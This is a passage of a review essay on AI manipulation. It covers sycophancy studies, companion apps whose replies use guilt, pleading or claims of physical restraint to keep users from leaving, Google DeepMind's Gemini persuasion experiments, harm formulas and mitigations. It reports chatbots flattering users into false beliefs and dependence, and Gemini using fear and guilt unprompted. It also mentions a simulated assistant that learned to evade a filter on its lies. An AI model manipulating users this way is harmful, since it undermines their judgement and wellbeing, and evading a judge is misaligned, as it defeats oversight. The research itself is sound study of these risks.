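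The users' own ratings are the most worrying result. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least moderate potential for any of the three forms received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Conversations in which the user had acted against their own values received a smaller share than average, often because the user regretted it. People seem to mark a chatbot down for this kind of harm only once they notice it.

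The study covers only one company's product, and two of its four authors worked for that company. It examines conversations one at a time, so it misses anything that builds up over weeks. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot rule out that a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him would have become more certain without a chatbot.

### What agreement does to people

Experiments can supply that comparison. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), later published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models side with the user. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every post. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

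They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Some talked to a sycophantic model and others to one less ready to take their side. The sycophantic model's users ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

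Part of this gap may come from the other model, which more often brought up the other person's point of view. A later set of studies therefore used a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without taking sides. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one of these studies, with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person more than a neutral one did.

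The main trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. By the end, users of the sycophantic version were almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people or become less humble about their opinions.

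Users felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks passed, but they did not become more certain of their views, which is evidence against the loop. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chatbot's memory was wiped after every conversation and most of the topics were everyday ones, so a loop that needs a growing history had little chance to develop. Still, if agreement reliably made ordinary people more certain with each conversation, some increase in certainty should have appeared.

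*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) examined attachment rather than agreement. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to one of five versions of the same model, which ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. The month of conversations did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health.

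Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The comparison with addiction is limited, because the differences were modest and a little sadness at parting is normal. But a company that measured only first impressions would have concluded that warmth was a success.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps offer the most direct evidence of manipulative replies. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges it said it was leaving, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

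On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used emotional tactics to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies did this.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

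| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time the person stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds |
| Claims to hold the user back physically | 13% | 63 seconds |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds |
| Says it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds |

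Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after the other tactics. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. For example, after a chatbot described grabbing their arm, one person offered to talk again after eight in the evening.

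An extra minute is a small harm, and a paid participant may tolerate more than someone who is late for work. It is also questionable whether this is an interaction failure. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, and in another experiment the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A reviewer could spot "Please don't leave, I need you!" in a single reply, without knowing anything about the user. The loop of agreement is a much better example of harm that can't be seen in any single message.

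### Does "interaction" blame the victim?

Calling manipulation an interaction failure risks implying that both parties are at fault. A company could say that its chatbot is fine for most people and that the problem is a few users who are lonely or ill, then settle for a warning label and some advice on healthy use. Klenk had the same worry about defining manipulation as hidden influence.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can contribute to a harm without being at fault for it. If a loose stair trips only customers with poor eyesight, their eyesight is part of the explanation, but the shop still has to mend the stair. Users in crisis can't easily change the state they are in, but the company knows that it will have such users and can change how the chatbot responds to them.

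Some research also suggests that users don't have to be unusually gullible to be influenced by sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that its effect hardly changed when they accounted for users' personality, background and attitudes to AI. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a simulated user follows the rules of probability perfectly when updating a belief. Even so, this user became more than 99% sure of something false significantly more often with a sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one.

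These findings give good reason not to blame users, but they weaken the case for classifying manipulation as an interaction failure. If a sycophantic chatbot affects nearly everyone in much the same way, a tester can find the danger by studying the chatbot alone, and "propensity" describes the problem well enough. Justifying a separate category requires evidence that the effect depends on the user as well.

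A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), found that people who trusted the chatbot or felt drawn to it at the start became more dependent on it. In the Claude.ai data, conversations with vulnerable or strongly attached users were more likely to have disempowering potential and to show signs of actual harm. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence, which would speed up the feedback loop between user and chatbot. A chatbot's agreement probably affects most people slightly and a few people severely. If so, calling manipulation a propensity explains the small general effect, but the rare severe cases are hard to explain without considering the user.

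Users also deserve to be treated as adults. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Someone who wants encouragement before a job interview isn't a victim, and a rule that forced every chatbot to argue with its users would be patronising and probably unpopular. But users can't make an informed choice about sycophancy unless they recognise it, and *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research showing that people are unlikely to notice it.

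### Manipulation without a manipulator

A hairdresser who praises every haircut flatters his customers, but few would call it manipulation. One could likewise say that a chatbot flatters its users without manipulating them, if they enjoy it and nobody designed it to mislead. On an account that requires intent, such as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's, the frightened saver had a bad adviser, but nobody manipulated her.

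Two papers offer ways around the missing intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing an intention to the system based on its designer's aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) relies on Klenk's indifference view, under which manipulation does not require a wish to trick anyone. Both approaches fit a chatbot whose makers reward it for approval, but they fit less well when its tendency to agree with users is an unintended result of training and the company is trying to remove it.

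The saver treats the chatbot's "yes" as a second opinion. If the chatbot would also have said yes to the opposite view, its answer is no evidence that she is right, yet it makes her more confident. Her reasoning now contains an error she cannot see, which is close to what most accounts of manipulation have in common. The hairdresser's praise is different because everyone discounts it.

Much of what Sharma and colleagues counted is not manipulation by this test. A user who asks for a break-up message and sends it unchanged has received what they asked for. They may regret it later, and the habit may be bad for them, but nothing has bypassed their judgement. Interaction failure is therefore a broader category than manipulation, and includes forms of dependence that deserve attention for other reasons.

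The users' enjoyment doesn't show that they weren't manipulated, since victims of a charming fraudster enjoy his company too. The experience isn't always pleasant, either. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, found that emotional dependence often went together with sadness. One participant felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to.

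### A failure, or a product that works?

If a company earns money from the time people spend on its app, a chatbot that talks them out of leaving may be doing exactly what the company wants, so the word "failure" may not fit. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, argues that a system's metrics miss most risks, but that when the goal is engagement, the metric itself may be the risk. When a chatbot guilt-trips a user into staying, for example, the company sees an improvement in its metrics.

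The audit of goodbyes gives this view some support. The five apps that tried to keep users from leaving make money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, while the one that never did so was built for well-being. But one app is a very small comparison group. The other five all profit from longer use, yet their rates of using these tactics ranged from 13.5% to 59%, so incentives can't be the whole explanation. The researchers talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and a possessive boyfriend character may cling to the user because that is his role. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the tactics came from instructions, training or something nobody planned, and whether the designers know about them.

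Commercial pressure might correct some of this. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and said how they would react. Those who saw the chatbot plead or claim to restrain the user were much more inclined to stop using the app. The hint that there was one more thing to say did not have this effect, although it had kept people in the chat longest. A company guided by its own user data would therefore drop the pleading and the claims of restraint but keep the hint.

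So manipulation counts as an interaction failure only if the company removes the behaviour once it finds out. If the company keeps the behaviour for the revenue, that is misuse, as with the sales-trained chatbot. The difference hardly matters to the user, which is one reason to design protections that don't depend on proving the company's intent.

### Long conversations, real users and usage data

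Treating manipulation as an interaction failure gives the deployer new duties. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model chooses the character's personality, decides whether it remembers past conversations, and holds the logs. Weidinger and colleagues therefore consider application developers best placed to study how people are affected, though they note that the same company often develops both the model and the application. Model developers are still responsible for testing the model itself.

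Evaluation has to change as well. Tests need to run for as long as real conversations do, and *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that they should reflect how vulnerable people actually use chatbots, which general collections of chat logs do not capture. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues compare three sources of evidence, each with a different weakness:

- Logs of real use are realistic and large enough to reveal rare events, but they raise privacy problems and seldom prove what caused what.
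- Controlled studies with people can establish causes, but they are slow, expensive and somewhat artificial.
- Simulated users are cheap and can talk for hours, but they may not react as people do.

The sources work best in sequence. A company could search its logs for a worrying pattern, such as a model agreeing more warmly as the user grows more anxious, and then run a trial to find out whether the pattern harms people. If it does, an automated test for that behaviour can replace further trials. For example, a developer doesn't need to repeat the experiment on goodbyes, and can check in an afternoon how each new version responds when a user wants to leave.

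Such a shortcut catches only behaviour that someone has already studied, so companies would have to keep monitoring how people use a product after release. The Claude.ai study shows they can do this on a large scale without staff reading private chats. To catch slow changes, they would also have to follow the same users across many conversations, which is more intrusive and should require consent.

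Regulators cannot rely on companies to report problems that raise their revenue. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues propose a central system through which users, teachers and therapists could report harm, modelled on the British scheme for reporting side effects of medicines. These reports would be incomplete and hard to verify, but they would reach an outside body even when the company's figures showed only satisfied users and longer conversations.

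## What one large study shows when ability and tendency are measured together

Most studies of AI manipulation measure either how often a model tries to manipulate people or how far it changes their minds. Akbulut and colleagues measured both in the same conversations. When they instructed a model to manipulate, it used manipulative tactics more than three times as often, but it was seldom clearly more successful. This is a problem for estimates of harm that multiply a model's tendency to manipulate by its ability to do so.

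### How the study worked

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people from crowd-working platforms. They ran nine studies, one each on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers divided them at random into three groups of roughly equal size:

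| Group | What participants did | What the model was told |
|---|---|---|
| Flip cards | Read cards that all favoured the same option | No model |
| Covert goal | Chatted for at least five exchanges | Promote one option, without inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone |
| Covert goal with orders | Chatted for at least five exchanges | Promote one option, using specific manipulative tactics |

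In the policy studies, each participant considered a national issue, such as whether Britain should withdraw tax breaks from private schools. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one of which worked better but was more likely to cause side effects.

The researchers then asked everyone to act on their opinion:

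| Domain | Commitment without money | Commitment with money |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a £3 bonus to a campaign group |
| Finance | Talk to a financial adviser | Invest a £1 bonus, which could double or halve |
| Health | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned at the end. Causing real harm would have been unethical, so the study measures whether people did what the model encouraged, which may or may not have been bad for them. In half of the financial task, the model promoted the safer fund. Investing the bonus could also have been sensible, since it was equally likely to double, stay the same or halve, which is a gain on average.

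Akbulut and colleagues counted two kinds of change in belief. They called a belief "strengthened" if someone who started out neutral or leaning towards the promoted option moved at least halfway from their starting score to the end of the scale. They called it "flipped" if someone who started out leaning the other way crossed the midpoint.

### Eight manipulative cues

To measure how often the model tried to manipulate people, the researchers counted manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics in its replies. They chose eight with the help of experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics:

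- **False promises:** offering a reward that the model cannot guarantee and that is very unlikely to come.
- **False urgency or scarcity:** pressing someone to decide by stressing a deadline or a shortage.
- **Appeals to guilt:** making someone feel that they are doing wrong, including by doing nothing.
- **Appeals to fear:** exaggerating real dangers or inventing new ones.
- **Othering and maligning:** attributing bad qualities to another group or unfairly blaming it.
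- **Social conformity pressure:** pushing someone to follow the norms of another person or a group.
- **Doubt about the environment:** undermining confidence in what other people, institutions or the news media say.
- **Doubt about perception:** making someone question their own memory, abilities or view of events.

Another language model judged every reply in the policy studies. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples that experts had labelled. On a harder set, made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time. On a small sample of these harder replies, experts agreed with the judge more than with laypeople, but their agreement with the judge was still weak (0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

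So the exact rates are uncertain. The comparison between the two AI groups is probably more reliable, because the same judge scored both. If the judge wrongly flags the same share of non-manipulative replies in both groups, the true gap is larger than the measured one.

### How often the model used them

When the model was instructed to manipulate, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common cues in both groups. People barely noticed whether the model had been instructed to manipulate. Participants in the policy studies rated whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves, and the average was 3.50 out of 5 when it had been instructed to manipulate and 3.64 when it had not.

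The 8.8% comes from conversations in which Gemini 3 Pro always had a hidden agenda, which most chatbots presumably do not, so it doesn't measure how often the model manipulates people spontaneously. The model was in roughly the position of a sales assistant whose employer has told it to push a particular fund and also to be honest. The figure is still worrying, because nobody had asked the model to use fear or guilt.

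The study's best evidence on spontaneous manipulation comes from simulated conversations, in which another model played the participant. When the researchers told Gemini only to help the participant reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. The rate with real people may be lower, because in the other two conditions the simulations produced rates of 22.3% and 64.5%, more than twice those in the real conversations. However, the researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively in simulations. Doubt about the environment was relatively more common when the model had no agenda, and some of those replies may have been sound advice to treat a source with caution.

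### How far people moved

Akbulut and colleagues report the outcomes as odds ratios. In finance, for example, 99 people in the card group strengthened their belief and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. In the group whose AI was told to manipulate, 316 did and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of about 4.8, the largest in the study. The share of people who strengthened their belief was 49% in the manipulation group and 17% in the card group, which is just under three times as high, not 4.8 times.

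The table compares both AI groups with the cards. The first number in each cell is for the model told to manipulate, and the second is for the model given only a covert goal. A value of 1 means no difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
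| Commitment without money | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Commitment with money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model usually did better than the cards in policy and finance. It affected people's actions less than their beliefs, and the increases in donations and in requests for financial advice were too small to distinguish from chance.

Instructions to manipulate made much less difference. The two AI groups differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes: strengthened beliefs in the finance domain and both belief measures in the health domain. They did not differ significantly on any outcome in the policy domain, the only one where the judge counted cues.

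The two differences in health may have little to do with manipulation, because the orders to manipulate may simply have made the model livelier. With only a covert goal, the model strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Participants rated it 2.78 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 3.32 for the version told to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health kept it close to the information in its instructions, making it repetitive and dull.

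### Fair arguments count as success

Like most persuasion experiments, this one counts both fair persuasion and manipulation as success. The researchers therefore call their measure "persuasive efficacy", although they use it as a stand-in for the harm that manipulation causes. They suggest that the conversations about finance may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, part of the effect in finance, the largest in the study, was ordinary learning.

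The choice of control group adds to this difficulty. People in the card group read one-sided arguments instead of talking to a chatbot, so the cards were also meant to persuade them. An odds ratio of 2 therefore shows that a chatbot with a persuasive goal outperformed cards with the same goal. It does not show how much of the advantage came from that goal and how much from people being able to ask questions. A fourth group that talked to a chatbot with no goal would have helped to separate the two.

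The researchers also checked which cues appeared in conversations where people changed their minds. Maligning others and casting doubt on the environment were associated with more change in belief. Fear and guilt were associated with less change in both belief and behaviour, possibly because people resent being frightened or shamed. But the model may also have used guilt because a participant was already resisting. The researchers did not correct these results for the large number of comparisons, so some of the links could be due to chance. A better test would assign tactics at random, with one group hearing only guilt trips and another only false deadlines.

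### Differences between domains and countries

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and that a result in one domain does not predict the result in another. But the ranking depends heavily on the cards. The health cards, which contained reviews supposedly from a focus group, strengthened 58% of beliefs on their own, while the financial cards, which contained analysts' opinions, strengthened only 17%. When told to manipulate, the model strengthened 59% of beliefs in health and 49% in finance, so it looks less effective in health mainly because the health cards were already so persuasive.

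Participants in India responded differently from those in the UK and the US on 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to take the actions on offer, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. British and American participants were more alike, with no significant difference on 7 of 12 comparisons.

These figures pool all three groups, including people who never talked to the model. They show that people in different countries respond differently to a questionnaire and a request for money, which is a good reason not to rely on British volunteers alone. They are weaker evidence that AI manipulation works differently across countries, because the Indian participants also considered different policies and funds. Participants in India might also have been more willing than those in Britain to donate to a campaign group after only reading cards.

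### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula shows how the four placements fit together:

expected harm = conversations × chance of an attempt × chance of success given an attempt × harm per success

Suppose an investment chatbot has a million conversations a year. All the values below are invented for illustration.

| Factor | Closest placement | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Misuse, because a fraudster can start as many as the service allows | 1,000,000 |
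| Chance of an attempt | Propensity | 2% |
| Chance of success given an attempt | Capability | 5% |
| Harm per success | Interaction failure, because the loss depends on the user's situation | €200 |

The chatbot makes 20,000 attempts, of which 1,000 succeed, and its customers lose €200,000. Halving any one factor halves the loss. A chatbot that tries more often can do more damage than a more skilful one. A second chatbot that tried in 40% of conversations and succeeded only 1% of the time would succeed 4,000 times and cost its customers €800,000, yet a threshold based on skill alone would rank it as safer than the first.

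The formula covers only outcome harm. A measure of process harm would count all 20,000 attempts.

The placements don't match the factors one to one. A fraudster adds conversations, and his instructions also make an attempt at manipulation more likely in each one. The wide differences between models in the tests by Kowal and colleagues suggest that the size of this increase depends on the model's training. A frightened customer may be easier to persuade and have more to lose, so interaction failure can also affect two factors.

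The chance of success is especially hard to estimate outside the laboratory. Tadepalli argues in a LessWrong post, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use persuasive models. This is a good reason to think that laboratory rates overstate the manipulator's chances. It is weaker evidence that the real rate is near zero, because fraud victims and voters seldom know which conversation changed their minds, and almost nobody is measuring the real rate.

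### When the factors depend on each other

Separate tests can supply the chance of an attempt and the chance of success for the formula only if changing one factor does not change the others. The policy results provide a rough check of this condition.

Among people who started on the other side, 31% flipped their belief in the card group, 46% when the chatbot had only a covert goal, and 49% when it was also ordered to manipulate. Those orders multiplied the rate of cues by 3.4. If the cues were the attempts and explained why the chatbot beat the cards, the orders should also have multiplied the covert-goal chatbot's lead of about 14 points by 3.4, and about 80% of people would have flipped.

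Part of the gap arises because the judge counted replies that contained cues, while each person could flip their belief only once per conversation. If every conversation had five replies and cues appeared in them independently, about 37% of conversations with a covert goal would have contained a cue, compared with about 84% of those with orders. If belief flips had risen in proportion to that 2.3-fold difference, about 64% of people would still have flipped.

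The study could have missed a modest benefit from manipulation. The observed rates were 46% and 49%. With about 500 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points in the other direction to about 10 points. But even 10 points is much less than the formula predicts.

The most likely explanation is that the cues did not cause most of the persuasion. Both versions of the model had the same goal and plenty of arguments for it. This would fit the finding in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of their study with champion debaters, that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. If ordinary argument was equally persuasive in both groups, the cues account for only one or two of the 14 points in the group without orders.

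Extra cues may also be less effective. A model that appeals to fear when the conversation suits it may do better than one instructed to use fear whatever the participant says. In that case, the chance of success per attempt falls as the number of attempts rises, and multiplying the two overstates the harm.

Multiplication can also understate how often manipulation succeeds. Suppose one customer in ten is unusually susceptible. The investment chatbot tries to manipulate 11% of this group and 1% of the others, which still averages 2%. Its attempts succeed 32% of the time with susceptible customers and 2% of the time with the rest, so a tester who recruited a representative sample of customers would still measure 5%. All four original values are unchanged, but the chatbot now succeeds about 3,700 times instead of 1,000 because it concentrates its attempts on the people most likely to give in.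 Williams and colleagues found that training on users' approval can produce this kind of targeting, at least with simulated users.

The formula gives the right number of successes if the tester measures success on the attempts the model actually makes, with the people it makes them on. It gives the wrong number when the two rates come from different people, or when "attempt" means a cue in one test and a whole conversation in the other. Akbulut and colleagues therefore have good grounds for recommending that developers measure tendency and success separately, but developers would also need to record both for the same users.

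### Google's tests from one model to the next

Google had already used a smaller version of this experiment to decide whether Gemini 3 Pro had reached its manipulation threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a trial with 610 people in the UK. Some chatted with a model that had to argue for a position and could use manipulative tactics if it chose, while the others read cards. The company compared Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

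| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative cues | Fewer | More, both with and without instructions to persuade |
| Changes in belief and behaviour | Better than the cards on most measures | Better than the cards on most measures, with no significant gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro |

Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold or come near the lower level that triggers an alert. It based this mainly on the changes in belief and behaviour, because the threshold concerns misuse and the framework covers outcome harm. The rise in cues therefore had little effect on the decision, though Google said it would monitor the model's behaviour and explore further safeguards.

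The larger study gives this approach some support, since more cues did not bring much more success there either. But 610 people are too few to rule out a modest gain in persuasive power. And the rise in cues *without* instructions to persuade deserves more weight than Google gave it. Those conversations were simulated and involved no adversary, so a decision about misuse is poorly suited to addressing them. Outside testers also sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. They, too, were mainly testing what malicious users could get from the model.

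In Google's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026), King also presents the larger study as a simulation of misuse. That description fits the AI group instructed to manipulate, but it fits the other AI group less well, because a company that gives its chatbot a sales target and tells it not to deceive anyone may have no harmful aim. King warns that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. He says that Google next plans to study audio, video, images and AI agents, and is exploring how to test persuasion on deeply held personal beliefs.

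Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), which covers its newest model, still assesses manipulation as a form of misuse, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. The manipulation assessment has grown from about three pages for Gemini 3 Pro to about fifteen, and is now the longest of the three. However, the chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate sections for weapons and cyberattacks but none for manipulation.

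## Who should prevent manipulation, and by what means

A developer can train a model not to manipulate people, the company that deploys it can restrict and monitor its use, and lawmakers can require protections for users, such as warnings. Of these measures, warnings have the best experimental support. In political experiments, people who learned that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them changed their minds about half as much. Learning only that it was an AI, which is what the European Union's rules require, made almost no difference. Training protects every user without any effort on their part, but there is little evidence on how far it reduces the manipulation of real people. The deploying company can catch harm that builds up over months, but only if it monitors private conversations.

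### Training a model not to manipulate

El-Sayed and colleagues recommend that developers start with the tactics most likely to do harm, such as deception and gaslighting. They put personalisation last, because a message can suit someone's interests without weakening their reasoning. Their methods include:

| Method | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The developer tells the model to be neutral, or lists tactics to avoid | Cheap, but can fail unpredictably |
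| A second model as detector | It flags manipulative replies so that the developer can block them | Determined abusers can get round simple versions |
| Changed rewards | Human or AI raters mark manipulative replies down during training | Human raters may miss a tactic, or like it |
| Inspection of the model's internals | Researchers look for the processes that produce manipulation | Large models are very hard to interpret |

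The problem with human raters is serious because flattery works by pleasing the person who judges it. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using AI to point out tactics that raters miss. But AI judges also make mistakes, as the one in Google DeepMind's large experiment probably did on the harder replies. A model can also learn to evade a fixed judge, as the simulated booking assistant did once a filter removed its lies. A developer that trains a model with one judge should at least test it with another.

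Inspecting a model's internals could help detect manipulation without anyone having to read a persuasive reply and resist it. Researchers already look inside models for signs that a model has identified a prompt as a likely test, but whether they could recognise manipulation this way is much less clear.

Companies also publish the rules they train their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both tell models not to manipulate users. Outsiders can check a model's behavior against a published rule, but the rule doesn't prove that the training worked. The *Model Spec* already told models not to be sycophantic when OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

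The clearest measured improvement is in refusals. GPT-4o often tried to talk a simulated person into plainly harmful acts, and some newer models almost never do, though Gemini 3 Pro regressed at one setting. The training behind these refusals may not stop a companion chatbot from making its user feel guilty, since nobody has made a harmful request for it to refuse.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical report, describes training that made language models, rather than people, much harder to persuade. The researchers had GPT-4o add the reasoning by which people resist persuasion to 9,566 records of human behaviour. They trained two Qwen models to imitate this reasoning, then rewarded them for keeping to positions they held strongly. When eight other models tried to change their opinions, the larger Qwen model shifted 49% less than before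 training. The report gives a 62% reduction for the smaller one, although the eight results it lists work out at about 60%.

This kind of training could protect an AI agent that shops or negotiates for someone, because a seller's chatbot may try to manipulate the agent instead of its owner. The training wouldn't necessarily make the agent less manipulative towards people. It also rewards firmness however good the opposing argument is, so the agent might ignore good reasons along with bad ones.

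Training a model not to manipulate protects even people who would ignore a warning, without any effort on their part. The developer may lose some customers, since many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot. The developer's training can't protect anyone from an open-weight model that somebody has retrained, or from a company that trains a model further on its own engagement figures.

### Limits on the companies that deploy a model

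A company that builds a product on someone else's model writes the model's standing instructions. The model's developer can forbid manipulative instructions by contract, and can also train the model to disobey them. Anthropic's constitution takes the second approach. It lets a business restrict what Claude does, but not have Claude manipulate users against their interests, for example through false urgency. Such training would help a sales company's customers even when the developer has no reason to close the company's account.

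Developers can test such a limit by giving the model a forbidden instruction and counting how often it complies. In Google DeepMind's large experiment, Gemini 3 Pro followed instructions to manipulate.

The limits are hardest to apply to fiction. Someone who chooses to talk to a possessive boyfriend character may want him to object when they leave, and a ban on clinging would spoil the story. One workable rule would let the character sulk within the story but require the app to let people go as soon as they say they really have to leave.

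Staged access means releasing a model or feature to a few people first. This limits how many people are at risk while the company looks for problems, but it delays the product and works only if the problems show up quickly. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, users of the warm chatbots became sadder about saying goodbye, mostly in the last week. A two-week trial of the same chatbots would probably have missed most of this change.

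California's Adam's Law, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, is about children who use companion chatbots. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it.

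According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the phone's operating system will usually tell apps the user's age bracket. If someone uses a web browser, the company will need another way to check their age. California's proposed regulations would accept an age estimate from a face scan, an identity document, or a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing else about the person, but not the user's word.

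Age checks allow strict rules that apply only to children, but some adults will have to show their face or ID to use a chatbot. The checks also miss people who are vulnerable for reasons other than age. A company that excludes children escapes most of the law's other duties, so a manipulative app for adults could stay much the same.

### Monitoring and privacy

A company can detect some harms only by tracking the same person over time. The maker of a companion app might notice that a user's conversations have grown from twenty minutes to three hours a day, or that he has stopped mentioning his friends. But people tell these apps things they would tell hardly anyone else, and a company that studies their conversations for signs of dependence could also use what it learns to keep them talking.

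Adam's Law reflects this conflict. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must by default stop the chatbot from using a child's earlier conversations in later ones. But the company must also act if it finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, and it is hard to find one without examining what the child writes. The company must then keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

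A company can intrude less on users' privacy by having a model classify the conversations and showing staff only the totals, as the researchers did in the study of 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. Staff can then tell whether an update has made a chatbot clingier, but they can't help a particular user in trouble, because they don't know who the user is.

Another option is to give the monitoring tool to the user. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that checks a chatbot's replies for five dark patterns, including sycophancy and brand bias, and warns the user about any it finds. It relies on an open-weight model, so a later version could run on the user's own computer without sending the conversation to another company. It is also independent of the chatbot's maker, which may profit from the behaviour the tool detects. But someone who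 is fond of a companion chatbot may not install a program that keeps flagging its replies, and a private tool doesn't alert a regulator to a pattern across thousands of users.

### Labels that identify an AI

The simplest protection is to label AI-written messages. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI had written it, some read that a human expert had, and the rest saw no author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label did not significantly change this effect, although 94.6% of the participants who saw it believed it.

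Labeling a live chatbot as AI also did not measurably reduce its influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Without a label, the chatbot moved people by 12.6 points. With a prominent AI label before the conversation and a banner throughout, it moved them by 13.1. The results ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

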